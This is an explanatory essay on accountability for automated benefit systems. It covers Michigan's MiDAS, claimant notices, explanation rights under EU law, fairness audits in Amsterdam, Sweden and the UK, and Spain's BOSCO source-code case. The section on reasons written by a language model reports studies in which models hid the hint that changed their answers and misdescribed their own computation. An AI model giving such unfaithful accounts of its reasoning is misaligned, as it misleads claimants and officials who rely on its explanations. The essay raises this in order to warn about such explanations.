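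Involving investigators seems to have helped, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. But the investigators did little to correct faults in the rules. Partway through its review of the second group, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency traced 72% of the reversals to averaged wages (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

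The agency promised to refund $20.8 million. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that the agency's penalty and interest fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

### A bad notice and a good one

The federal court held in 2021 that Michigan's forms did not adequately inform people that the agency was accusing them of fraud. The invented benefits office could easily write a letter with the same fault. One of its claimants reported earning £300 in January, her employer's payroll return showed £900, and the model flagged her claim. A bad notice might read:

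> **Notice of review (Form B12)**
>
> Our records show a discrepancy in your claim. Did you intentionally provide incorrect information? Yes / No. Respond through your online account within 10 days. Failure to respond may affect your entitlement.

She cannot tell from this which month or figure is in dispute, or what would settle it. A better notice would be:

> **Did we pay you too much for January? Please reply by 3 April.** You told us you earned £300 in January. Your employer told us £900. If £900 is right, we paid you £300 too much, because your benefit falls by 50p for each extra £1 you earn. We have not decided anything yet, and your payments will continue. A computer model picked your claim for checking. Four in five of the claims it picks turn out not to be seriously overpaid. An official will decide. There may be a simple explanation. For example, travel expenses do not count as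 earnings. Please send us your January payslip online, by post or at any office. We will send you a receipt. If you do not reply, we will telephone you and contact your employer before we decide. We will not treat silence as an admission. You can call the number above to ask for more time, or to see or correct the information we hold. The person who answers can change your record. If we decide against you, you can appeal, and you will not have to repay anything until the appeal is over.

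This notice costs more to act on because somebody has to make the calls. It also shows a dishonest claimant what evidence the office has. But an honest claimant can't answer an allegation without seeing that evidence, and most people who receive the notice will have done nothing wrong. The office should send it by post as well as online, especially when the claim has ended and the claimant has no reason to log in.

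European and British data protection law also lets her get a copy of her data and have errors corrected, whether or not software made the decision. The right to a copy would have helped here, because her full file would have included the payslip that the software did not show the official.

### Explaining the result

Suppose the office decides in April that she must repay £300. It could explain the decision itself, or the score that led an official to open her file.

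| Kind of explanation | What the office might tell her | How she could use it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule applied | Benefit falls by 50p for each £1 of earnings, so £600 of unreported earnings means £300 to repay | Check the sum, and argue that expenses are not earnings |
| The factors that counted | The gap between the two earnings figures raised the score most, and a recent change of job raised it slightly | Check whether those facts are right |
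| The smallest change that would alter the result | The model would not have flagged the claim if the payroll return had shown £450 or less | See which figure to dispute |

She most needs to know the rule, because the debt depends on her earnings and a high score is not a legal ground for it. The factors behind a score, and the smallest changes that would have led to a different result, matter more when the score itself decides the outcome, as it often does with credit.

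Lists of factors and smallest-change explanations can both mislead. The factors listed for a complex model are usually estimates, and two estimation methods can rank the same factors differently. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed smallest-change explanations in 2017 as a way to explain a decision without disclosing the model. But several changes may each be enough to alter the result, and an office could choose to report the least embarrassing one. For example, it might tell a claimant about the gap in her earnings but not that a different postcode would also have kept her below the threshold.

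In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how much explanation people can demand for an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she needed her own data, the formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the year around her assessment, so that the woman could check its account.

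The Court of Justice required an explanation, which is easier to read but harder to check. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a passage quoted by datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A complex formula would not meet that standard, but telling her how much different data would have changed the result might. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on each side, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). A clear explanation serves most people better than a formula, but someone who suspects that the explanation is false still needs an expert, or an authority willing to examine the model.

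The ruling concerns solely automated decisions, so an agency whose officials are meaningfully involved can avoid it. In some of those cases, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the explanation must come from the organisation that used the system, not the company that built it.

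Article 86 would probably not cover a European system like MiDAS. The federal court described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and the Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

The date when Article 86 starts to apply is also open to argument. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, which would include Article 86. But the 2026 amendment postponed to December 2027 the rules that classify benefits systems as high-risk. An agency could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

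### Reasons written by a language model

An office that uses a language model to assess claims could ask the same model for its reasons, but those reasons may be inaccurate. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, tested this problem. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a note suggesting the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In the other cases, the models typically argued for the new answer without mentioning the hint. These explanations tended to be longer than the accurate ones, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is accurate.

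A second Anthropic study that year traced the internal steps a smaller model used to add 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model gave the method taught in school, carrying the one.

The tests used exam questions and arithmetic on older models, so the percentages may not hold for a benefits office in 2026. But the underlying problem remains, and Mahale's experiments with a small agent showed that even someone who can rerun a system may struggle to verify its stated reasons.

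A false reason can hurt a claimant more than no reason. If a model refuses a claim because of something in the claimant's name but generates a letter saying a payslip was missing, the claimant will send a payslip, which does not address the actual cause of the refusal. The office should therefore take its reasons from the rule, the evidence and the official's recorded findings, and use the model only to put them into plain language. An official should then check the letter against the file. Where the law requires reasons and the only explanation of a decision is one the model generated, the office should make the decision again without the model.

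### Keeping the money during an appeal

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeals court ruled that two agency supervisors were immune from the claims of the last four people suing over MiDAS. These claimants had stopped receiving benefits before MiDAS flagged them, and the state took their money months or years later, after sending notices that offered an appeal. No earlier case, including *Goldberg*, had clearly established that this was unlawful. The court left open whether the notices had violated the constitution.

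Michigan's agency later made a similar mistake during the pandemic. According to the Michigan League for Public Policy, it pursued people for overpayments while their appeals were undecided because its software could not distinguish disputed debts from settled ones. A $55 million settlement covering more than 23,000 workers followed. Under it, the agency may not collect until people have exhausted their appeals and had a chance to request a waiver (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit*, 2025). With the same protection, the invented office would permanently lose some money. A block in the payment software, triggered as soon as an appeal arrives, would at least apply the protection to everyone.

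American courts have also intervened over systems that reduce a service or threaten a job. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, federal courts held that the state's notices had to explain why a budget had fallen. In 2016 the trial judge found the formula itself too unreliable to be constitutional. The judge required the state to test it regularly and ensure that people had suitable help with appeals.

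Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement about home-care hours with an algorithm, and some disabled people lost many hours a week. In 2018 a state judge barred the algorithm because officials had not given the public proper notice of the new rule. The ruling required officials to consult the public lawfully but did not require the algorithm to be accurate.

Houston's school district used scores from a company's secret software to evaluate teachers and could dismiss them over low scores. In 2017, a federal judge ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check the calculations. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

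### Compensation

Bauserman had his money back by the time his case reached Michigan's Supreme Court, which had to decide whether the state could also owe him damages for violating its constitution. In July 2022 the court ruled by four votes to three that the state could. People can sue the state for damages over such a violation unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government, or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. The ordinary benefit appeals were not an adequate remedy, because they dealt with whether people were entitled to benefits and Bauserman was complaining about how the agency had taken his property. The court assumed that his allegations were true because the state had asked to end the case before trial.

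Two of the dissenters argued that only the legislature can create a right to sue for damages, and that courts can still order an unconstitutional practice to stop. But by 2022 such an order would have achieved nothing, because the agency had stopped making automatic fraud decisions seven years earlier. An agency that only has to refund the money it seized is also left little worse off.

The state settled for $20 million three months later, and a judge approved the deal on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports that 3,206 of the 9,989 people who had come forward qualified. They recovered about $5.2 million in losses and split another $3 million equally, about $940 each, with extra for hardship. The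 lawyers received about $6.6 million.

Many people whom MiDAS wrongly accused had never paid anything, so they had no seized money to recover. Others had missed the six-month deadline for these claims. The court ruled in 2019 that the six months ran from the first seizure, and the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) acknowledges that this ruling reduced the number of people eligible. An agency could spare people a lawsuit by paying interest and a fixed sum whenever it reverses a seizure.

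The 2022 ruling covers the state, but an appeals court has refused to extend it to local governments. The *Reeves v Wayne County amicus brief* (2025) asked the Supreme Court to take up that question.

### What appeals cannot reveal

Appeals resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, or about 7%, while 62,784 were never appealed. People who did appeal usually won. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to a state audit, only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding.

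If the audit's rate held throughout, about 4,600 appeals succeeded. A manager could have read that as an error rate of 7% across all the findings, which might look tolerable, or as 92% of the cases that people appealed. The later review puts the true rate at around 72%. Nobody could have worked that out from the appeals, because people who appeal have received the notice, understood it and had time to respond, and they probably have a stronger case than most.

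An office must investigate a random sample of decisions, including those nobody has complained about, to learn its error rate. Appeals are better for identifying the kind of mistake it is making. Once one claimant had shown that averaged wages produced a false accusation, Michigan's agency could have searched its records for every other finding based on averaged wages and written to the people affected without waiting for them to appeal.

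## Auditing results for error and discrimination

A results audit investigates a random sample of decisions to measure how often a system is wrong and whether it is wrong more often for some groups than for others. The FBI's auditors mainly check whether staff followed the rules for a search. But staff can follow the rules and still get wrong results, as Michigan's investigators did when they relied on averaged wages, so someone also has to check the outcomes.

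### The procedure

An auditor of the invented benefits office could work through these steps:

1. Set the standard before seeing any results, including which errors matter, which groups to compare and how large a gap is too large.
2. Get access to the office's records and, if possible, its model.
3. Draw random samples of flagged and unflagged claimants.
4. Find the true outcome for everyone in the samples, using investigators who do not know whom the model flagged.
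5. Compare the error rates for each group.
6. Publish the results, with the counts behind each rate so that others can redo the sums.
7. Retest whenever the model changes, and again once it is in use.

An office that sets its standard after seeing the results can usually choose one its model meets. Kun describes a similar sequence, taken from a 2024 review of 435 audit tools. That sequence starts earlier, with finding out that a system exists, but has no stage for updating the system.

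The true outcome of a case is often hard to establish because someone has to define it. Sweden's social insurance agency checked a random sample of claims from parents who had taken days off work with a sick child. It labelled a claim as fraud if the agency had wrongly paid for two days or more, though nobody had investigated whether the parent meant to cheat. *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, an audit by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, found that nearly a quarter of the mistaken claims counted as fraud under this rule. A four-day threshold would have reduced that share to just over 6%.

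What an auditor can find out also depends on what the agency hands over, willingly or under legal compulsion.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Compare how often the system flags each group, or submit test cases | Whether the flags were right, and what caused a gap |
| Data and documents | Calculate error rates, and check how staff labelled past cases | How the model treats kinds of case that are not in the data |
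| The model itself | Change one input at a time and see how the score moves | What officials do with the score, and whether the inputs are true |

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a model may favour a group on one characteristic and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel out and the totals look equal. An auditor who has only the totals would not detect either bias.

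### Two groups in the invented office

Across all claimants, the office's model has a precision of 20%, a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 4.1%. Suppose the claimants belong to two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Seriously overpaid | 1,600 | 400 |
| Flagged | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Rightly flagged | 800 | 200 |
| Precision | 27% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 50% | 50% |
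| False-alarm rate | 2.8% | 9.2% |

A person in group B who was not overpaid is more than three times as likely to be flagged as one in group A, and nine in ten of group B's flags are wrong. A manager who looked only at detection would miss this disparity, because the model detects overpayments about equally well in both groups. Both groups have the same overpayment rate, 2%, so a difference in overpayment cannot explain the gap. The model may rely on something, such as irregular earnings, that is more common in group B but is a poor sign of overpayment there.

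The office can calculate its precision from the files it flagged, but its detection rate also depends on how many of the 95,000 unflagged people were seriously overpaid. Suppose auditors investigate 2,000 of them at random and find that 21 (1.05%) were seriously overpaid. That rate implies about 1,000 people among the 95,000. Sampling error could easily shift the rate by 0.45 percentage points either way, so the office has probably missed between roughly 570 and 1,430 people. Its detection rate is therefore between 41% and 64%. The false-alarm rate stays at about 4.1% across this range because nearly all unflagged people were not seriously overpaid.

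Even this sample is too small to compare the groups. It would include only about 380 people from group B, of whom perhaps four were overpaid. The group's detection rate could be from about 30% to 80%. Investigating 2,000 unflagged people from each group would make the range for group B about as narrow as the range for the whole office. At 20 minutes a file, that takes about 1,330 hours, and most of the people investigated will have done nothing wrong. Auditors can avoid contacting many of them by checking payroll records first.

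### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The office might want to equalise precision, detection and false alarms across groups. If overpayment is more common in one group than in another, it can't. The three measures are linked by a formula, in which p is the share of a group that was overpaid:

```
false-alarm rate = detection rate × (1 − precision) / precision × p / (1 − p)
```

For the whole office, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.8/0.2 × 0.02/0.98, or 4.1%. The detection rate times p is the share of the group that the model rightly flags. Multiplying this by (1 − precision) / precision gives the share of the group it wrongly flags, and dividing by 1 − p converts that to a share of the group's blameless members.

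If precision and detection are the same in two groups but p differs, the false-alarm rates have to differ too. Take two other groups, X and Y:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Seriously overpaid | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged | 500 | 1,000 |
| Rightly flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Precision | 20% | 20% |
| Detection rate | 50% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 4.1% | 8.3% |

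To lower group Y's false-alarm rate to 4.1% and still find half of its overpaid members, the model could wrongly flag only about 390 people in that group. Precision would then be 34% in group Y and 20% in group X, so an official would have more reason to believe a flag on someone from Y. Only trivial cases, such as a model that never makes a mistake, avoid this problem.

The formula became well known through a dispute over COMPAS, an American score for predicting rearrest. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals more often than white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, rejected that way of measuring bias. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the formula in 2017.

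Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* overstates the result when it likens the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. The result rules out equality on every measure, but a poor model can often improve on all of them at once. The invented office could not use the formula to excuse its treatment of group B, because overpayment is equally common in groups A and B. An office that wants to use this defence should first show, with a random sample, that overpayment rates really differ between the groups. If officials have investigated one group more for years, their records will contain more overpayments in that group whether or not overpayment is more common there.

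Choosing which measure to equalise is a political decision. Lighthouse observes that governments often prefer measures of how reliable a model's flags are, while civil-rights groups often look at who bears the burden of investigations. The choice should depend on what happens after a flag, because false alarms do the most harm when the office stops payments, while missing people who need help is worse when the office offers it. A minister or an elected council should make the choice in public, after hearing from claimants, and within the limits of discrimination law. Data scientists can work out the effects of each option, but they have no electoral mandate to choose one. Auditors should still publish all the measures, so that people who disagree with the choice can see its effects.

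### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam scored welfare recipients for fraud risk on 315 characteristics. Lighthouse Reports (2023), which used freedom of information laws and the courts to obtain technical details of such systems, found racial and gender bias in Rotterdam's model. The city told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes write that migrant mothers in deprived areas were worst affected. They argue that anyone could have identified the bias before launch, from documents alone, by examining the model's categories against the history of Dutch welfare. Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, and van Schie and colleagues date its end to 2023.

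Amsterdam wanted to use its model, Smart Check, to investigate fewer benefit applicants, reject a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The model scored applicants on 15 characteristics, excluding gender and ethnic background, and referred anyone who scored above 0.56 to an investigator. The city trained the model on past investigations, which it admitted staff had labelled somewhat subjectively.

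The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse's figures for this first version show how much depends on the measure:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
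| False-alarm rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The results differ by measure because staff had judged a larger share of non-Dutch applications worth investigating (about 60%, against 47% of Dutch ones, calculated from the figures). Some of that difference may be bias, if staff were quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants.

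Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise wrongful flags as a share of all applicants in each group. The aim is reasonable, but this measure favours groups with a higher proportion of blameless applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had about a 35% chance of being flagged, compared with about 26% for a blameless Dutch applicant.

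To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to Western applicants who had not deserved it and non-Western applicants who had. This almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But full-time parents were already more likely than others to get a false alarm, and the reweighting widened that gap, which the city had not been trying to fix.

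Based on this analysis, the City of Amsterdam listed equal treatment as an advantage of the new approach in its entry in the Dutch algorithm register. From June to August 2023, the city used the model on all incoming applications. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, which were hardly any more likely to find a problem than the caseworkers' investigations. The city shelved the model in November 2023.

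A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the reversed bias was harder to explain. The city also could no longer compare the model with its caseworkers, because the model had replaced them completely. Leaving a random tenth of applications to caseworkers would have kept that comparison possible. Still, the retest showed Amsterdam within months that its bias correction had not held, and the city stopped using the model.

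European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records with Lighthouse, so the city ran the audit's tests on its own computers and returned only the totals. Lighthouse thinks other governments could copy this arrangement, but it requires auditors to trust the government they are auditing. The city could have altered the numbers, though Lighthouse saw no sign of this. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results. An inspector who could watch the tests run would not have to trust the city as much.

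### Sweden's social insurance agency

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used a model to choose which claims from parents of sick children to investigate. Its supervisory body, the ISF, examined the model in 2018 and concluded that it failed to ensure equal treatment. For three years from October 2021, the agency refused requests for information from Lighthouse Reports, including one for figures it had already published. But the ISF gave Lighthouse the data the agency had withheld.

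Lighthouse's data covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. Lighthouse did not get the model's code or its list of variables, so it could measure gaps but not trace their causes.

| Comparison | Selected for investigation | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.08 times higher for men |
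| Foreign to Swedish background | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times higher for foreign background |
| No degree to degree | 3.3 times | 3 times | 1.19 times higher for no degree |
| Below to above median income | 3 times | 3 times | 1.09 times higher for below median |

The random cases are the most valuable part of the data because they show how common mistakes were among people the model did not flag. In that sample, women made no more mistakes than men, though a sample of about 1,000 could miss a small difference. The model was selecting women for checks and missing men who had made the same mistakes. An audit of precision alone would have found little wrong, because precision was almost equal for women and men.

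In each of the other three comparisons, the group that the model selected more often made up a larger share of its selections than of the mistakes in the random sample. Flags were nevertheless more precise for that group, which the agency could take as evidence that the model was targeting the right groups.

The agency rejected the ISF's findings and wrote its own fairness test, though it is unclear whether the agency has ever used it. The first part of the test compares a group's share of the model's selections with its share of a random sample. The group fails if its share has doubled, halved or changed by more than 30 percentage points. The second part applies only to groups that fail the first. It compares a group's share of all flags with its share of correct flags and allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points. When Lighthouse ran the 2017 data through the test, only people with higher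 education failed the first part, because their share had halved, and every group passed the second.

In the invented office, group B makes up 20% of claimants and 40% of flags. Its share of flags is exactly double its share of claimants, so it fails the first part, and the second part shows that the group accounts for only 20% of the correct flags. If the model had flagged 1,990 people in group B instead of 2,000, the group's share of flags would have been just under double, and the agency would not have investigated further.

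Försäkringskassan mainly replied to Lighthouse that a human investigator always makes the final decision. That protects people from losing money over a false flag, but not from being investigated. Sweden's data protection authority opened an inspection in June 2025. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency took the model out of use during the inspection, and that the authority closed the case that November because the risks had ceased. The inspection therefore ended without a ruling on whether the model had discriminated. The agency said it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act. It also said it now gets absence data from employers, which it expects to be fairly accurate.

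### The UK's fairness analysis

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. An official reviews each request that the model rates as high-risk. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model referred requests from different groups for review in 2024–25, and how often officials then refused them.

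| Group | Rate of referral | Share of referrals that officials refused |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The figures are ratios that compare the age groups with people aged 35–44 and the last row with UK nationals. DWP also found that people aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred, but they made up only 0.1% of the cases.

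DWP treats it as a good sign when the two ratios move together, since a group with more fraud should get more referrals. The model does badly by that standard for people over 45. The result for non-UK nationals is less clear. Officials refused about the same share of referrals for non-UK and UK applicants, so the model's precision was about equal for both groups. But the model referred non-UK applicants 2.27 times as often, so they were also at least 2.27 times as likely to get a wrong referral, which means the model fails on the measure Amsterdam chose.

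DWP concluded that concerns about discrimination were minimal, and kept the model running while promising to retrain it. Parts of its case are strong. Officials do not know that a referral came from the model, and they also receive some random low-risk requests, which makes it harder for them to assume that a referred request is suspect. High-risk requests that they approved were delayed by a median of one day. However, DWP counts every refusal as a correct referral, even when the official was wrong to refuse, so wrongful refusals improve the model's record.

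DWP could also have used the low-risk requests to estimate detection and false-alarm rates for each group, but it published neither. It used them only to calculate that the model is 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a random sample. DWP describes that sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means the same percentage of each type, because if the sample were half high-risk and half low-risk, the model could not be more than twice as good.

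In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter from the department's top official, Schofield (2025) admits that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances. The department knows how to run one, since it samples benefits that make up 91% of its benefit spending to estimate fraud and error, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Schofield also puts the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) calculates that this is less than 0.2% of advances a year, and quotes a Public Law Project researcher who thinks it raises doubts about whether the tool is proportionate.

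The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, also looked into the model. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that DWP showed the IMA classified information, which satisfied the IMA that nationality is not one of the model's inputs, and that the IMA took no further action. That assurance proves little, because Amsterdam's model did not use ethnic background either, and DWP's own figures show that its model refers foreigners more than twice as often.

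DWP wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in July 2026 about an assessment of the model's effectiveness. In October an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and what the rates were by protected characteristic, the legal term for traits such as race, sex and age. The minister answered in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing another model, which picks existing claims for review.

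### Missing data and small groups

DWP's 2025 analysis covered only one protected characteristic, age. DWP analyses a trait only if at least 70% of people have answered the question about it, and too few of the Universal Credit claimants whom the model rated high-risk had answered the optional questions about ethnicity and other traits. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis in February 2024 had also found disparities by disability and marital status. In 2025, DWP instead compared claimants by whether they had reported an illness and whether they claimed as a couple, but warned that neither is a proxy for a protected characteristic.

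The 70% rule sensibly guards against misleading results from incomplete responses. Suppose the invented office asks flagged claimants which group they belong to, and 60% of group A answer but only 30% of group B, who trust the office less. The office would count 1,800 flagged people in group A and 600 in group B. Group B would seem to be flagged 1.3 times as often as group A, when the true figure is 2.7. But if an agency does nothing more when too few people answer, it never has to find out whether it flags one group more often than another. According to Trendall, Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

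An agency could ask a random sample of claimants for their ethnicity, through a body that does not decide their claims, and follow up those who do not reply. This would be better than waiting for claimants to return a form. Or a national statistics office could match the flags to census records and return only totals for each group, so that no benefits official learns anyone's ethnicity. Guessing ethnicity from names and postcodes is cheaper, but wrong guesses put people in the wrong groups, which usually makes a gap between groups look smaller.

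Even with complete data, disparities are hard to judge in small groups. DWP calls a disparity "notable" if the ratio falls outside 0.80 to 1.25, and Ferrara warns that fixed limits like these give false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. Suppose the model flags 30 people in a small group, and its true precision is 20% for every group. On average, six of those flags would be correct, but chance alone would put the ratio outside DWP's limits about half the time. In a large group, a ratio of 1.2 could mean thousands of extra investigations and still fall within the limits. DWP also tests whether each difference could be due to chance, which deals with the false alarms but not the missed gaps.

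### Who pays the auditor

Agencies and suppliers often choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to apply a lenient standard, or to leave out a group whose results might look bad. Disability News Service's *DWP forced to release report that includes ‘outrageous’ revelation* (2026) reports an example involving benefit assessments written by people, in which the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) admitted that the auditors it had used to check the quality of the reports were on secondment from the private assessment companies.

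Public auditors are less exposed to this, and in Sweden a public supervisor found the problem. But they may lack technical staff, and the agency can reject their findings, as Försäkringskassan did. Where an agency has to hire a private firm, an outside body could pick the firm and set the standard, and the agency could pay into a common fund. Publishing the counts for every group also helps, because a second auditor can then easily check the first one's conclusions.

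### Changing one detail of a case

Language models need another kind of test, because when an office uses one to summarise files or suggest a next step, there is often no single true outcome to compare the result with. Kun describes an older method for detecting discrimination, in which two testers who differ clearly in only one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord. Auditors can test a language model the same way by submitting one file twice with a single detail changed.

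Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 closed claims and makes two versions of each, one with a name common in group A and one with a name common in group B. The model recommends a check on both versions or neither in 958 pairs. In 30 pairs it recommends a check only for the group B name, and in 12 only for the group A name. If the name made no difference, the 42 pairs with different results should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Having a group B name instead of a group A name therefore adds about 18 checks per 1,000 claims, or 360 if the office runs the model on all 20,000 people in group B.

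Some pairs will get different results only because the model generates its words partly at random. The auditor should therefore also submit identical copies to measure how often results differ by chance.

The auditor has to use the same model version, instructions and documents as the office, and the detail the auditor changes must be one that the law treats as irrelevant. If entitlement depends on nationality, for example, changing a claimant's nationality may properly change the result. The new detail also has to fit the rest of the file, or the result may change only because the name no longer matches the birth certificate.

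Where the model only writes a summary, the bias may be in the wording. If it summarises the same case under two names, one summary might read "did not report £600" and the other "concealed £600". People who cannot see the names could rate how suspicious each summary makes the claimant sound, and officials could decide the case from each summary.

This method needs only the system's outputs, so outsiders could use it if the office gave them a test account. But it finds only the bias that the auditor thinks to look for. Real claimants in group B may differ from those in group A in how they write, which documents they have and how regularly they are paid. A model could treat them unfairly because of these differences, even if the name doesn't affect its decisions.

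## Opening the code, or proving compliance while it stays secret

Someone who can read a program may notice faults that test cases miss, such as a group of claimants that its rules leave out. Publishing code also lets people read the rule an office applies to them. In Colorado, that rule differed from the law more than 900 times. But agencies have reasons to keep some code secret, and cryptographers have found ways to show that an agency followed a rule without revealing the rule.

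### An electricity discount in Spain

Vulnerable households in Spain can get a discount on their electricity bills, the *bono social*. Since 2017, government software called BOSCO has decided who qualifies. The electricity company enters an applicant's details, and BOSCO checks them and returns a green or red flag, which the company must follow. The company does not see some of the personal data behind the result, which protects the applicant's privacy. However, BOSCO normally gives neither the company nor the applicant a reason for a refusal, according to the Spanish Supreme Court's ruling *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025).

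Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public institutions, received dozens of calls from people who thought BOSCO had wrongly refused them. *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), by the free-software campaign group FSFE, describes a retired widow who was entitled to the discount even if her income was above the usual limit. BOSCO rejected her automatically. Civio also told the court that BOSCO required large families to give a form of consent that the regulations did not mention.

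In 2018 Civio asked the responsible ministry for BOSCO's specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which the council considered protected by intellectual property. Civio found its first errors using the released documents, and reported in *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) that BOSCO was turning down eligible people. But only the code can show whether the program follows its specification.

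Nobody knows how many people BOSCO wrongly refused. FSFE reports that about 1.5 million people got the discount under the new system, down from 2.4 million before, though an estimated 4.5 million were eligible. The government had also tightened the rules, and Civio partly blamed a complicated application process and poor information, so software errors explain only some of the gap.

Two lower courts refused Civio access to the code, in 2021 and 2024. They relied on a government IT official's warning that attackers could study the code for weaknesses, then read data on applicants' disabilities or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

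The Tribunal Supremo overturned those decisions in September 2025. It accepted that the state owned the copyright but found the usual reasons for protecting it much weaker, because the state had written BOSCO to carry out a public duty and not to sell it. The government's security experts had said that disclosure makes the weaknesses of any program more serious. The court replied that if such a general risk were enough to refuse disclosure, nobody could ever obtain any code. It also thought that errors were harder to detect because BOSCO gave no reasons, and that automation multiplied their effect.

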